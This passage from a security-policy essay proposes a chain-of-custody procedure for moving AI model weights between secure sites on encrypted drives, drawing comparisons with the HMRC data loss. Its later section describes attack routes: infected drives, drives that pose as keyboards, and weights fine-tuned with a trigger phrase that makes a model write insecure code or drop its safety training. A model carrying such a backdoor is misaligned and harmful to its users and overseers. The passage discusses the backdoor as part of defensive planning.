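One such reason is that a thief has to take a drive that somebody is expecting, so the loss is likely to be noticed. An eavesdropper on a cable can record everything without anything going missing, and keep the recording until the encryption fails. The developer also cannot guard the whole cable. The draft requires hardened or alarmed conduit for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even when the traffic is encrypted. That is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly across a country.

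A fast link is also available all the time. A link that matched the drive's 370 megabits a second could carry 4 TB a day, whether or not anyone had approved a transfer. An intruder who took over the machines at one end might use it to move weights somewhere less secure. A drive carries data only when somebody loads it and takes it out of the building.

This argument is strongest for monthly deliveries. With daily exchanges, an approved drive leaves every day, and the couriers become almost as regular a channel as the cable. A developer that needed to exchange terabytes every day might therefore do better to improve the link than to run a daily courier service. That depends on answering a question the draft leaves open, which is how to provide spares for devices that cut the connection when they fail. Without spares, one fault could stop the training run. The draft also notes that government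 contractors can use encryption devices certified by the NSA to a higher standard than the one it requires.

### What the draft requires of the drives

The draft's only instructions for handling the drives are to encrypt them and transport them "with appropriate physical safeguards". It does not specify who carries them, how to seal them or when to report one missing. HMRC's guidance was similarly vague, requiring a senior manager's clearance without making clear how senior.

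The draft supplements controls from ten of the families in NIST's catalogue, but not from Media Protection, the family that covers discs and drives. The draft describes itself as partial, so this omission does not imply that drives need no rules. The plan is to build the complete version on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Department of Defense's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

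myctrl.tools' *MP-5(3) Media Transport* lists one relevant control under IL6, a named custodian for media that leave a controlled area, but gives no IL6-specific details. The custodian can hand over to someone else as long as it is always clear who is responsible. FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)* covers the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Its two stricter sets of requirements, called baselines, make organisations account for media in transit and document each journey, but none of its baselines requires a named custodian. Whether a developer has to appoint one therefore depends on which baseline it starts from.

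Governments have more detailed rules for their own secrets. The US Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), which covers some of the department's most closely held programmes, has separate sections on accountability, annual inventories, package preparation, couriers, transport plans and destruction. An SL5 developer would need similar instructions before sending its first drive.

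### One transfer from request to erasure

The procedure below is one way to fill the gap. It is for moving a 2 TB weight file from a training site to a second site 12 hours away by road.

An engineer at the second site requests the model in writing, giving a reason and the version needed. Two people who don't work for the engineer have to approve the request. The draft requires at least one of them to be a weight custodian, from the most thoroughly vetted of its five groups of staff. They first ask whether a 500 GB, 4-bit version would be enough. A request that gets no answer is treated as refused. HMRC handed over its full database twice without a senior manager's approval, and nobody with authority asked whether the auditors needed all of it.

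Two custodians then write the file to a new drive on a machine used only for this task. The machine encrypts the file with a random 256-bit key. It writes only the approved file, because an 8 TB drive holding a 2 TB file has room for three more models of that size. The machine also calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and staff enter it in the register with the drive's serial number. Random keys would have prevented HMRC from relying on a seven-character password, and automatic encryption would have protected Set C, which the fraud unit burned without a password.

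The file key travels separately from the drive. Both sites have a hardware security module with the same master key, which custodians installed in person when the second site opened. The training site wraps the file key with this master key and sends the wrapped key over the network only after the drive has arrived. The wrapped key is small enough to fit within any limit on outbound data. At HMRC, sending the key later would have prevented a mistake in March 2007, when, as the auditor remembered it, he received the discs and their passwords together. It would have changed little in October, because the IT officer was already holding the password back until the discs arrived.

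Next the custodians put the drive in a locked case with a numbered seal and record the number. Sandia National Laboratories' *Transport and Shipping Security SOP Template* (2022) calls for all packaging to be tamper-evident, and also tamper-proof where possible or tamper-resistant otherwise. A seal shows the recipient whether somebody has opened the case, for example to copy the drive before sending it on. It would not have helped HMRC find Set A, because the parcel never arrived to be inspected. It might have been useful in March, when the discs spent a weekend at the auditor's home and nobody could have told whether anyone else had used them.

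Two couriers take the case directly to the second site, and both stay with it throughout. This is stricter than normal practice for American military secrets. The Department of Defense provides two-person control on its courier network only for certain nuclear command and control material. The second courier adds less protection than keeping the decryption key separate, because neither courier can read the drive. But a state might be willing to hold a stolen drive for years in the hope of decrypting it, and bribing two people is harder than bribing one. Even one courier would have been an improvement on the method used at HMRC, where the IT officer left the discs in an out tray for an untracked postal service.

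At every handover, the person giving up the case and the person receiving it both sign the log with the time and the seal number, so the register always shows one current custodian or pair of custodians. TNT kept no such record for Tax Post, so the searchers in 2007 did not know where the envelope had last been. The March transfer was little better documented. Poynter quotes an official who wrote that the auditor had promised to "guard the data with his life", yet witnesses later disagreed about who had given him the discs.

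The case is due 12 hours after it leaves, and the register raises an alarm at 14 hours unless the second site has confirmed its arrival. Someone on duty at the training site then calls the couriers and starts a search. If the case is still missing, the custodians destroy the file key, and nobody can then decrypt the drive unless the encryption fails. By comparison, HMRC filed its incident report after 21 days.

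When the case arrives, two custodians check the seal and request the key. The receiving machines decrypt the file, recalculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the register. In March, HMRC's auditor asked for a simpler check, the total number of records, so that he could tell whether he had copied them all. The fingerprint detects altered data as well as missing data, whereas a count would have detected only missing records.

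The last step is to erase the drive once the second site has a working copy. Two people destroy the file key and every wrapped copy of it, wipe the drive and record that they have done so. NIST's catalogue includes a rule that two people must authorise erasure, but none of FedRAMP's baselines include it. At HMRC this step would have dealt with Set C, which stayed in the locked room without a password although nobody needed it. It would also have settled how the auditors would dispose of the discs, which the IT manager had asked in March. Returning the discs did not erase anything KPMG had copied from them to draw its sample.

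The procedure requires at least seven people: the engineer who makes the request, two people who approve it and can also load the drive, two couriers, and two custodians at the second site. That much work per file is reasonable for 60 files a year. It would be hard to sustain for 730, and tired staff would probably start signing the log without looking at the seal.

### What a drive can bring into an isolated system

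A drive that carries weights between enclaves brings outside data into the receiving enclave. Isolation keeps attackers from reaching that enclave over the internet, so a drive that staff expect and will plug in themselves is an attractive way in. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists the malicious placement of portable devices among the ways to attack sensitive systems.

In 2008, the year Britain introduced its rules on removable media, somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive, and that the code spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems, from which it could send data to servers under foreign control. The military banned flash drives for more than a year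 afterwards.

In a weight enclave, such code would have trouble sending out a whole model, because the outbound limit would still apply and the next drive would go to another enclave. It could do more harm by sabotaging training or by spreading from site to site on the drives the developer delivers.

Under the draft, enclaves may run only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed, so an unknown program on a drive should not start. Data from outside has to wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for malicious content, and people review whatever the software flags. But the staging rule covers "external data", and a drive from the developer's own enclave arguably contains internal data, so a developer could plug it straight in and still comply with the wording. Treating every arriving drive as external would be safer.

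Screening the files is not enough, because a drive contains a small computer. An attacker who reprograms it can make the drive identify itself as a keyboard and type commands into any machine it is plugged into. Some older formats for weights can also contain code that runs when a computer loads the file. To deal with both problems, the second site can plug the drive only into a disposable receiving machine that never gets the key. This machine passes the encrypted files into the enclave, which decrypts them and accepts only a format that cannot contain code.

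FedRAMP's strictest baseline includes a rule from NIST's catalogue that organisations wipe portable devices before connecting them. The training site can wipe a new drive before loading it, but the second site cannot wipe the drive on arrival without erasing the weights. Wiping may also leave the drive's own software untouched. NIST's ban on portable devices with no identifiable owner, which is in all of FedRAMP's baselines, is easier to apply here. Staff at the second site refuse any drive whose serial number is not in the register, including one found in the car park.

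Altered weights are harder to spot than malicious software, because they are just numbers and the model may seem to work normally. An attacker could fine-tune a copy to behave well until a particular phrase appears in its input, then write insecure code or ignore its safety training. Ordinary tests would probably miss this unless they included the phrase.

Most forms of encryption now in use also detect tampering, so someone who intercepts the drive but lacks the key cannot substitute a different model unnoticed. The fingerprint adds protection against someone who has the key, as long as the fingerprint reaches the second site separately from the drive. Otherwise, that person could replace both the weights and the fingerprint.

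A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the ones the training site sent, so the check would still succeed if an intruder altered them before the custodians loaded the drive. The developer can reduce this risk by having two people sign a fingerprint as soon as training ends and comparing every later delivery with it. Each compressed or fine-tuned version has different bytes, so it needs its own fingerprint and a record of which approved version it came from.
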